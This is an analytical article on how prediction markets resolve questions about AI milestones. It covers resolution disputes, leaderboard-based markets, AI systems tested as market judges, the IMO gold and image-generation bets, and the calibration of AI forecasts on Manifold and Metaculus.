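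An average over all contracts is a poor guide to AI questions. A market on AI writing is much more likely than a typical contract to end in a dispute, because whether a blog post has "comparable depth and insight" is a matter of opinion, while a football match has a score that everyone accepts.

### Four ways for the rules to run out

Many disputes are about a word that the rules don't define well enough. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, people traded more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market on who would perform at the game and over $10 million on a similar one on Polymarket, according to the law firm Steptoe. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics. Polymarket decided that this counted as a performance. Kalshi declined to rule and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).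 Cohen (2026) reports that at least one Kalshi trader complained to the federal regulator.

Large sums can depend on one adjective. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace. Even when a market defines its terms, traders may disagree about the words in the definition. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive "intended to establish control" over any part of the country. American forces then captured President Maduro, and the US government announced that it would run Venezuela. Traders argued about what the US had intended, and the market resolved NO.

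Disputes also arise when the rules don't name the source that decides the outcome. In April 2026, Kalshi's rule for a "top AI model" market named no leaderboard, even though different rankings can put different models first. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI used Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Even if traders assumed this market would do the same, they might not have been able to identify the winner, because Arena has separate leaderboards for text, coding, images and other tasks.

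A market's outcome can still be disputed if its rules set a standard of proof but don't name a source to settle the question. In 2024 Polymarket asked whether Donald Trump's son Barron had been involved in creating a cryptocurrency called DJT. The market was to resolve YES if "a preponderance of evidence" suggested that he had. UMA voters decided that the evidence didn't meet that standard, and Polymarket publicly said they were wrong, according to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA's resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*. Both had the same public evidence, and neither could use the rules to show that the other had misread it.

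Evidence can also arrive late. In 2026 Polymarket traders disagreed over a sale of bitcoin by Strategy, a company known for accumulating it. Strategy sold before the market's deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards. People who bet on YES could argue that the event had happened in time, while those who bet on NO could argue that nobody had evidence of a sale when the deadline passed. Both positions are reasonable unless the rules say whether the deadline applies to the event or to the announcement. Polymarket's quick settlement makes this problem worse. If someone proposes NO soon after a deadline and nobody objects within two hours, the market settles as NO, even if a company report the next morning shows the answer was YES.

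Barnett avoided this problem by applying his deadline to the published account of a test, not to the test itself.

Finally, a source can revise its answer. Kalshi's rule for its market on the 2025 Oscars audience was to resolve it when a major news organisation published the figure. The New York Times published one within minutes of the ceremony, without saying that it was preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first figure, as its rule required, so people who had correctly predicted the size of the audience lost.

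Disputes can arise when the use of a word changes gradually. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky, who usually wears military clothing, would put on a suit. When he first appeared in a jacket that might have qualified, most news organisations didn't call it a suit, and UMA's voters ruled that it didn't count. Over the following months he wore similar outfits, and reporters began to call them suits. The voters then had to choose between following their earlier ruling and following the press's current usage. They changed sides several times before settling on NO.

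### Markets on the best AI model

Polymarket's regular markets on which company has the best AI model avoid most of these problems by relying on Arena. For the June 2026 market, Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* defines the best model as the one with the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 30 June. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* adds that if the site is down, the market stays open until the leaderboard returns, or uses another source if it never does. There is no known UMA vote on any of these markets.

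The rules are easy to apply, but the answer depends on technical choices that most people would never associate with the phrase "best AI model". One is whether to use "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer better. The June market used scores without this adjustment, while the December 2025 market shown in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* used adjusted scores. Two markets that differ in this way could close at the same minute and resolve in favor of different companies.

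The race is also often close. On Arena's scale, a model that leads by 10 points should win about 51.4% of head-to-head votes, and one that leads by five should win 50.7%. Arena treats models within five points of each other as statistically indistinguishable, but Polymarket still has to pay out on one company. If two companies have exactly the same score, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet wins, so Google would beat xAI.

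Arena also changes how it calculates the scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 12 May 2026 it began counting votes from an experiment that had turned 10% of ordinary chats into contests between two models. It planned to add older votes from the experiment over the next month and warned that scores might shift slightly. Users in the experiment favoured the model on the left of the screen and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to, and Arena tried to correct for both biases. The new votes and the corrections both affected the text leaderboard, weeks before the June market closed. With companies a few points apart, such a change could decide a market even if no model got better or worse.

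Some revisions are larger. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, including coding, using only votes from 1 July onwards. This might have changed the outcome of a market based on the coding leaderboard, but not one based on the text leaderboard, which wasn't among the four.

A model's first Arena score may no longer come from people. Arena has trained an AI system on millions of past votes to predict which answer users will prefer. The system can rank a new model in under an hour, and Arena labels the result "AutoEval" until enough human votes arrive. In Arena's tests, these scores ranked pairs of models correctly more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points. That is accurate enough for choosing a model to use, but less reassuring for a bet on two models three points apart. A company that released a model on the morning of the deadline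 could conceivably take first place on a provisional AutoEval score alone. Polymarket seems to have noticed this, since the rules for its *Best AI model on August 31?* market include a note on models marked "AutoEval".

### AI systems as judges

AI systems might also resolve markets, which would be much cheaper than paying staff and faster than a UMA vote. Kota tested this on the 1,189 Kalshi questions mentioned earlier, treating Kalshi's rulings as correct. He gave three models, all small or old by late 2026 standards, the same search results for each question. The best model agreed with Kalshi 82.4% of the time, and a vote among all three, weighted by their confidence, agreed 83.4% of the time, compared with 59% for answering NO to every question.

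The vote helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If three models were each right 82% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases.

Agreement was still useful as a sign of which answers to trust:

| How the three models answered | Questions | Share correct |
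|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agreed, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota therefore suggests letting AI settle the first group, which is nearly half of the questions, and sending the rest to people. About 12 of the 563 answers would still have been wrong, and a site would need a way for traders to appeal.

He sorts the errors into five types. In the simplest, the search missed the crucial fact, as when none of ten articles mentioned that Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*. In another, the models got the timing wrong. They had only old forecasts of the S&P 500 share index, and treated the lack of later data as proof that it hadn't reached a certain level. Models also made things up. When asked whether the word "Star" appeared on a Taylor Swift album, one treated the question as being about a performer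 called Star. Sometimes all three models shared a bias, such as not counting a bill as law unless an article explicitly reported that it had become law.

The fifth type is supposed to arise when models debate. Kota had models read one another's reasoning and answer again, and accuracy was only 76%. He attributes this to models giving up correct answers after reading confident arguments from others. His figures don't support this as the main cause, because debate changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. That suggests debate was useless, but not that it was harmful. The models must already have been doing worse before they read each other's arguments.

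Other tests have found higher accuracy. Kota cites a study by Chainlink in which an AI system resolved 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly, including 99.7% of those on sport but only 84.3% of those on politics. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, had AI systems write 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements. An expert checked 100 of the results by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and found four errors. However, the researchers had already discarded any question that an AI wasn't very sure it could later resolve, and a real market can't choose its questions that way.

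Two of the four errors were failures to annul a question. The expert thought three of the 100 questions should have been annulled because the necessary data didn't exist, but the AI systems annulled only one of them. Gemini by itself wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. This weakness would matter most in conditional markets, such as Barnett's on Hanson.

The AI systems also struggled to establish that something hadn't happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, a search would turn up thousands of reports, so finding none is good evidence that it didn't attack. But finding no reports of a new entry on a sanctions list is very weak evidence that there wasn't one, because journalists may not have covered it. Somebody has to search the list itself, which the AI agents often couldn't do if it meant filling in a form or clicking through a database.

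Newer models are presumably better at all of this. Alexander has also suggested using AI before a market opens to write pages of edge cases that would bore a human, though he expects that an AI will eventually hallucinate a rule. But even an excellent researcher would have had trouble with the Alexander market, because an AI could resolve it NO only if it was confident that nobody had published a qualifying test anywhere, including on an obscure blog.

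## How were other questions about AI milestones settled?

The International Mathematical Olympiad takes place every July, so nobody had to set up an experiment to find out whether an AI could win gold. Each country sends six students who haven't yet started university, and they attempt six problems. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. A question about the Olympiad had a fixed date, new problems and experienced markers, none of which Barnett's markets had, but traders still argued for years about what would count as an AI winning gold.

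### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would become powerful. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts differed, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of this happening by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%.

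Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal and Christiano had given it 8%, so if an AI won, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, the observer should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). The bet could show whose forecast was better, but not that either was good. Both men thought gold unlikely, and if an AI won it, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned.

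A Manifold user then opened a market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This rule spared the creator from marking proofs, but it favoured YES in borderline cases. If Yudkowsky had a 50% chance of accepting a doubtful result and Christiano had a 20% chance, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept it was 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. Yudkowsky also had a reason to be generous, since a YES would raise his standing. Manifold's cash-prize version of the question resolved N/A in December 2024.

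The deadline caused more trouble than the judges. The market's title originally read "by 2025", which could mean before the year began, and in July 2024 it changed to "by the end of 2025". That left five months after the 2025 contest for a new AI to attempt the problems. In early 2025 one Manifold trader argued that OpenAI's o3 model should count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another, who bet Ṁ10,000 on NO, replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it was attempting. Christiano agreed with the second trader and said he would judge only the 2025 contest. He later conceded that if Yudkowsky claimed victory because of an attempt late in the year, the market would probably resolve YES anyway. In that case, he wrote, he and Yudkowsky had been predicting different events.

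Christiano also wrote much more detailed terms than those of the original bet. The AI had four and a half hours for each day's three problems and had to settle on one proof per problem. A company couldn't adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred complete attempts and report the best, though a hundred companies could make one each. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would become suspicious if more than a week passed between the contest and the attempt.

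### From 85% to 40% to 93%

In 2022 one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and said his mana would be locked up for years. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points out of 42, which was a silver medal score and one point short of gold, although they took much longer than the students. The price had reached about 85% by early 2025. It then fell, and commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* put it at about 40% just before the July 2025 results.

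Much of the fall was probably due to the weak performance of publicly available models. A Manifold trader pointed out in the spring that o3 was terrible at Olympiad problems. But OpenAI and Google had stronger unreleased models, and OpenAI's did better than even many of its own researchers expected. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, and the price jumped to 93%. Google announced the same score two days later.

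Both companies' models scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. They lost all seven points on problem 6 and none on the others, so Christiano's rule against partial credit made no difference.

The Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI hadn't arranged this, so it had three former medallists mark each of its proofs and required them to agree. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) sensibly points out that OpenAI published its proofs, so somebody would probably have spotted a serious error.

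The conditions were harder to check than the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying that his organisation couldn't validate how much computing power the companies had used, or whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, showed why this mattered by imagining changes to the students' contest. A team leader might give the students several days per problem, let all six work together, submit only their best answers, or quietly withdraw if none was good. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that struggled to win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed in advance.

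Tao's objection is a good reason not to compare the AI systems' scores closely with the students', or with each other. It mattered less for the bet because Christiano's terms allowed some of what Tao described. An AI could pursue a hundred approaches at once and choose among them automatically, as long as it finished in time. Traders had to trust the companies about the time limit and the absence of outside help.

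### One result, several verdicts

Other markets asked what sounded like the same question and came to very different answers.

| Market | What YES required | After the July results |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet | Either man acknowledges that an AI succeeded | 93% |
| Manifold, list of school olympiads | An AI wins gold in the contest | Resolved YES |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | People outside the company can use the AI to produce the solutions | Resolved NO |
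| Polymarket | One of two named prize challenges shows that an AI has won it | YES traded at 0.1 cents |

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had resolved its mathematics option YES by about the time of Google's announcement. The Polymarket question had attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in volume, according to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. The question's rules first said that any AI should win gold by the end of the year, but then named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize as the resolution sources. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest began, and neither OpenAI nor Google had done so. Yudkowsky had noticed this requirement in 2021 and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction fail even though the ability existed, so he had limited his own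 forecast to the ability.

Polymarket's question for 2026 used the same two sources, yet Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* recorded trades at 82 cents in June. Perhaps some traders expected an open model to win. Volume was only $6,000, so the price may also reflect traders who read the title but not the rules.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) led to an open dispute. Its creator resolved it NO on 29 July because MathArena, an independent testing project, had found that no public model came close to gold. A trader pointed to a new paper in which researchers had got Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems. The creator rejected this because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He argued that the official solutions were public by then, and that anyone could get all six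 problems right by putting the answers in the prompt. He offered to refund YES bettors twice their potential winnings if someone found a prompting method that got one of the eligible models to gold in 2025 and then did about as well on the 2026 problems. The offer was fair because nobody could have tailored the method to problems that didn't exist yet.

The difficulty of the problems also affected the outcome. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had anticipated such luck, estimating that an AI that could do only the more mechanical kinds of problem would win gold in 10–20% of years. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by 2025, and neither company's model solved it. Yudkowsky has the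 better claim to have won the bet. It is unclear whether either man formally acknowledged the result, as the market required, but traders evidently expected one of them to, since the price was 93%.

### Scott Alexander's five pictures

Alexander was also on one side of a bet about AI. In June 2022 he had been trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It often drew the right objects but muddled how they fitted together, for instance by giving one figure's feature to another. Alexander thought that better models would soon fix this problem, known as compositionality. A reader called Vitor disagreed, and they bet on whether an AI could handle five prompts by June 2025:

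- a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

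The AI would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was correct in every detail.

Allowing ten images per prompt made the bet much easier to win than it sounds. An AI that gets every detail right in only one image out of ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of producing at least one correct image in a set of ten. Its chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts, and so winning the bet, would be about 77%.

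This was a private bet, so it has no price history, but Alexander describes his repeated attempts to settle it in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

| Date | AI system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Failed |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | Alexander claimed victory, but an independent evaluation rejected it |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 and Midjourney | Fell short |
| Late 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | May have passed, unconfirmed |
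| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Passed |

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, only three months into a three-year bet. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and some of the details he accepted were doubtful. Someone who has bet on an outcome will tend to interpret unclear details, such as a blurry bell on a llama's tail, in their own favor. He withdrew the claim after other people had judged the pictures. The later systems' failures suggest he was right to do so, and he lost nothing by waiting because the bet had more than two years left.

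Publishing exact prompts left much less to argue about than a phrase like "comparable depth and insight" does. It also gave developers three years to train an AI on those five scenes, though there is no sign that anyone did. Readers who tried new combinations in July 2025 found that the AI got most of them right too. They still disagreed about details, such as whether a basketball was red, or orange under reddish light.

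### Ideas good enough for an encyclopedia

Jacob Pfau's market on encyclopedia-worthy philosophy, described earlier, depended entirely on its three judges. Each judge would rank the AI's idea alongside three from the Stanford Encyclopedia and pass the AI if its idea came third or better. The market would resolve YES if at least two judges passed the AI.

Traders on Manifold persuaded Pfau to change the procedure. He had each judge select and summarise the encyclopedia entries for the next judge, so that he could not choose dull ones himself. He also clarified that the AI's idea had to be original. A trader who had expected a plausible rehash to be enough then sold his YES shares and bought NO.

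In late 2025 the price was about 10%, and Pfau thought that traders were underestimating how much luck was involved. He posted a calculation, done with the help of GPT. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a judge prefers the AI's idea to any one encyclopedia idea. The chance that the AI avoids last place with that judge was supposed to be

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)³,

because the AI comes last only if it loses all three comparisons. If the judges decide independently, the chance that exactly two of them pass the AI is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three do is *p*³. Together these give

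P(YES) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

To estimate *p*₀, Pfau guessed that AI ideas would match the encyclopedia's around the time of a future GPT-6.5, which he put 200 points above the existing models on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A model with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of comparisons, so the existing models would win about 25%. With *p*₀ = 0.25, *p* is 58% and the chance of YES is 62%, close to the 60% Pfau reported.

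The formula for two or more judges is correct, but the one for avoiding last place isn't, because it treats the three comparisons as independent when they all involve the same AI idea. If that idea loses to one encyclopedia idea, it is probably weak and more likely to lose to the others.

The mistake is easiest to see when all four ideas are equally good. Each idea has a 25% chance of coming last, so the AI's idea avoids it 75% of the time. Pfau's formula gives 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The AI's idea has a 1/2 chance of losing the first comparison, a 2/3 chance of losing the second if it lost the first, and a 3/4 chance of losing the third if it lost both. Multiplying these gives a 1/4 chance of coming last, not the 1/8 that the formula implies.

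With the correct figure of 75%, the chance of YES is 3 × 0.75² − 2 × 0.75³, or about 84%, compared with 96% using Pfau's formula. For weaker AI ideas, the correction depends on how much ideas vary in quality. If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for AI and encyclopedia ideas, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the AI's idea beats one encyclopedia idea | Passes one judge: Pfau's formula | Passes one judge: corrected | YES: Pfau's formula | YES: corrected |
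|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 22% | 18% | 12% |
| 25% | 58% | 46% | 62% | 44% |
| 50% | 88% | 75% | 96% | 84% |

Pfau's own estimate of the AI's quality therefore implies a 44% chance of YES. That is still far above the market price, which was between 16% and 19% in mid-December, so he was right that traders who agreed with him about the quality should have bought YES. A price of 16% is fair if the AI's idea would beat an encyclopedia idea only about one time in eight, which is a defensible opinion of AI philosophy in 2025.

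He was also right about luck. Judges who ranked the four ideas at random would produce a YES 84% of the time, since the AI only had to avoid last place. Careless or confused judges would therefore have helped a weak AI, but they would have lowered the chance of YES for an AI that was better than the encyclopedia.

Pfau had been betting on YES while designing the test and helping to choose the AI's ideas. He announced in November that he would stop trading before the experiment began, so that nobody would treat his bets as inside information. But he didn't promise to sell the shares he already owned. On 13 December he was still preparing instructions for the judges, and the market was due to close on 2 January 2026. It is unclear how the judges ranked the ideas or how the market resolved.

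A newer competition also has a panel of philosophers judge AI philosophy. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) describes the judges as good but notes that they lean towards technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. Choosing judges from particular areas can favour one side even if every judge is fair.

### Milestones that depend on a test or a confession

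Some questions may stay open long after an AI has the ability, because nobody has arranged to demonstrate it. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI exists that could pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. Judges in this test chat by text with AI systems and people, and try to tell them apart. The test is adversarial because the judges try hard to expose the AI and the human participants try hard to prove they are human. For detailed criteria, the market refers to a Metaculus question that Barnett wrote and to a bet between futurist Ray Kurzweil and software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which Kurzweil wins if an AI passes by 2029.

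A 2025 experiment used a much easier version of the test, with conversations of about five minutes. People picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to act like one, so they did worse than chance. The traders agreed that this didn't count, since they expected expert judges and conversations lasting hours.

One trader sold his shares after concluding that the market depended on whether anyone would run the test and whether anyone would build a leading model that would falsely claim to be human, which AI companies train their models not to do. He considered both unrelated to how intelligent AI was. The question's wording requires only that an AI capable of passing the test exist, so a judge could resolve it without a test, though it is hard to see how the judge would know. Traders also discussed the possibility that Kurzweil or Kapor would simply concede.

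In early 2026 the market's headline was "2038 expected", an average of the possible years weighted by their probabilities. This average is easy to misread because all years from 2049 onwards count as 2049. If traders put a 52% chance on 2028 and a 48% chance on 2049 or later, the average is 2038, even though they give that year no chance. The headline had earlier been 2031. AI was progressing rapidly when the date moved later, so the change makes more sense if traders increasingly doubted that anyone would hold a proper test than if they had become less impressed with AI.

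Resolving Alexander's question on whether an AI will be able to generate "a full high-quality movie to a prompt" in early 2028 depends more on taste. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, though it only has to be "pretty good". The AI doesn't need to be publicly available as long as someone confirms that it exists, so if a company only demonstrated it privately, Alexander would have to decide how much to trust the company's account. In June 2026 the price was 32%, with 4,463 traders, according to *Markets by Scott Alexander*. His question on whether an AI could write poetry indistinguishable from that of a great Romantic poet was at 50%, with 233 traders.

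Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* requires an original article in one of about 26 leading philosophy journals. The AI has to choose the topic, do the research and write the paper without human help, and the editor and reviewers mustn't know that an AI wrote it. The review is an unusually good blind test, because experts have their own reasons to read the paper carefully. The creator also counts a paper that the journal accepts but then withdraws after learning that an AI wrote it.

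One trader, however, doubted that journals would knowingly accept work by AI before 2029. In that case, an academic would have to submit the paper under their own name, wait for it to be accepted, and then admit the deception, possibly ending their career. If they kept quiet, the question would resolve NO, because the journal would look the same as if no AI had succeeded. The market was at 45% in mid-2025, with only 46 traders.

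Metaculus' *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post* has the same difficulty, because it covers only posts whose AI authorship was secret when the site's editors chose them. A blogger would lose much less by confessing than a philosopher would, so the secret is more likely to come out. The forecast is of little use because its median date, 4 September 2025, has passed and only 14 people contributed to it.

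### How little would have changed the result

These questions differ in how small a change would have reversed their outcomes.

| Question | The AI's ability | The evidence | The judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, Manifold | One lost point would have prevented gold | Public proofs, but mostly the companies' word on conditions | Either of two named men could settle it |
| Olympiad gold, Polymarket | Enough for gold, but not under both prizes' conditions | Had to come from one of two prize challenges | Little discretion once a prize challenge announced a winner |
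| Alexander's pictures | Improved until it was sufficient | Anyone could inspect the images | Rejected the first claim |
| Pfau's philosophy | Affected the odds | Three rankings of four ideas | Two opinions could decide it |
| Philosophy journal | Necessary | Needs a confession | Reviewers first, then the market's creator |

The AI's ability to make pictures mattered most in Alexander's bet. A strict judge could delay his win, but the pictures kept improving and the disagreements shrank. The Olympiad score was closer to the threshold, but whether an AI reached it depended as much on that year's problems as on the markers.

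Pfau used only three judges, so his result could easily have been different with other ones. Even if every AI idea had been as good as the encyclopedia's, about one experiment in six would have ended in NO. A larger panel would have reduced the role of chance, but more reviewers can't help settle the philosophy journal question if the academic who submitted the paper never comes forward.

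## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Nobody can judge a probability forecast from one outcome, so researchers pool large numbers of resolved questions. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published the largest such study in PNAS in October 2026, using about a million questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, as Tabarrok reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

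That is good news for prediction markets in general, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy on AI. Michael Gilead, one of the researchers, told the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. If 2% of the questions were about AI, and their prices were 20 points too high on average, the overall figures would be off by only 0.4 points. When the researchers looked more closely, they also found consistent over- or underestimation in some important areas.

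### Manifold's AI markets

A much less formal study gives separate figures for AI. In August 2026 a LessWrong user called Expertium had Claude Opus 5 collect Manifold's yes-or-no markets that had resolved YES or NO, along with their past prices, and posted the results as *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* Expertium removed about a third of the markets because they lasted less than seven days or attracted fewer than three traders. The study used each remaining market's price three days after it opened, halfway between opening and resolution, and three days before resolution.

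The 4,215 markets tagged "ai" had a base rate of 31.8%. Their Brier skill score was 0.165 at the first point, 0.312 at the second and 0.637 at the third. Always forecasting 31.8% would give a Brier score of 0.217 (0.318 × 0.682). Early prices scored 16.5% lower than that, at about 0.18, and late prices 63.7% lower, at about 0.08. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect to score 0.18 if all her forecasts were either 24% or 76%, and 0.08 if they were all either 9% or 91%.

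| Manifold tag | Markets | Base rate | Early skill | Midway skill | Late skill | Early Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 | 0.181 |
| AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 | 0.196 |
| Language models | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 | 0.198 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 | 0.164 |
| ChatGPT | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 | 0.161 |
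| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 | 0.171 |

Traders had a better early Brier score on AI safety questions than on questions about timelines or language models, but they showed the least skill on AI safety. Their Brier score there looks good only because so few of the questions resolve YES. Someone who always forecast 24.4%, the share that resolved YES, would already score 0.184.

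The other differences between timelines, language models and safety are small. With 316 markets on language models, the gap between 0.113 and 0.165 could easily be chance, and by the end skill was almost the same for all three tags. The exception is ChatGPT, which traders forecast well from the start. Expertium couldn't explain why, but many of those questions may have been about the next few weeks of an existing product.

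Mathematics was near the bottom of the study's 100 topics, with a skill of 0.050 early and only 0.394 three days before resolution. Expertium had expected it to be one of the easier subjects. Mathematics may be hard to forecast because a proof can appear without warning, whereas elections have polls and a scheduled date.

### Markets with a year to run

Expertium also sorted Manifold's markets by how long they lasted. Three days after opening, markets that went on to last about a year had a skill score near zero, so their prices predicted outcomes hardly better than the base rate did. Prices varied from market to market, but the variation barely helped to predict the outcomes.

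Long-lived markets had overtaken short-lived ones in skill by three days before resolution. A market that opens in January on what AI will do by December may therefore be very informative in late December, when people need the forecast least, but nearly useless in January.

Markets with more trading had better forecasts, up to about Ṁ10,000. Skill was close to zero in markets with very little trading, and most of the improvement came with the first Ṁ1,000. Beyond Ṁ10,000, skill stayed level or got worse. If that pattern applies to Barnett's markets, the forecast on Alexander, with Ṁ130,000 traded, should be no more accurate than the one on Hanson, with Ṁ5,000. The forecast on the 2030 version, with only Ṁ571 traded, should be less accurate than either.

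Early prices were also too high across Manifold as a whole. On average, prices exceeded the share of markets that resolved YES by about 8 percentage points after three days, 6 points midway and 1 point near the end. If every price is 8 points too high, correcting them all lowers the Brier score by only 0.08², or 0.0064. The larger problem is that early prices don't separate the questions that will resolve YES from those that won't.

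### Why Expertium withdrew the study

A LessWrong commenter noticed that Expertium had filtered the markets using information from the future. Someone looking at a three-day-old market can't know whether it will last a week or attract a third trader. Filtering on such information introduces look-ahead bias, which can make good forecasts look bad.

Suppose 1,000 markets stand at 40% on their third day, and the price is right, so 400 will resolve YES. In 60 of those 400, the event happens before the seventh day. The filter drops these 60 but keeps the 600 that resolve NO at a later deadline. Of the 940 markets left, 340 resolve YES. That is 36%, so the traders seem to have overestimated by 4 points.

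Sorting markets by how long they lasted causes a similar problem. A question on whether AI will do something by December can resolve YES on any day, but it normally resolves NO only at the end. For example, if traders correctly give an AI a 25% chance of succeeding by June and a 15% chance of first succeeding after that, the January price will be 40%. Among such markets still open in July, only 15 in 75, or 20%, will resolve YES. A study of only the long-lived markets would make the January price look twice as high as it should have been. This may partly explain the near-zero skill of year-long markets.

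Another kind of selection has the opposite effect. A study of resolved markets leaves out those still open, and a question about 2030 that has already resolved has probably resolved YES. Including these early resolutions makes forecasts look too low, because the matching questions that will end in NO are still open. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) tests this on Metaculus data, in which 35 events had occurred before their scheduled resolution dates. They made up only 1.7% of the sample, but including them visibly changed the calibration curve. AI questions with distant deadlines are particularly prone to this bias.

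Expertium accepted the criticism and planned to filter by each market's closing date instead. But when a market resolves early, Manifold replaces its closing date with the resolution date, so the original deadline is lost. Expertium found that other solutions made the results hard to interpret, and withdrew the post to fix it.

The numbers are therefore provisional. The improvement between the first and last snapshots is so large that a better method would almost certainly still show some of it. The 8-point overestimate is more doubtful. *The knowability of the future*, the preprint of the PNAS study, found that prices on the four sites became well calibrated early, while there was still a lot of uncertainty.

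### Metaculus' older record

Metaculus has scored AI forecasts for longer, but on far fewer questions. In 2018 and 2019, it ran a tournament with the AI Index that collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had been resolved by then.

A larger review in 2023 had less favorable results. Metaculus staff examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI, on which the median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A version of the forecast that gave more weight to people with good records and moved the result away from 50% scored 0.182. The staff were responding to a claim, based on a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions, that Metaculus forecasts on AI were "near chance".

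They argued that the median forecast's Brier score of 0.207 is clearly better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%, and that AI questions may be hard to forecast. In a simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved YES, someone who always said 30% would have scored 0.21, only slightly worse than the median forecast.

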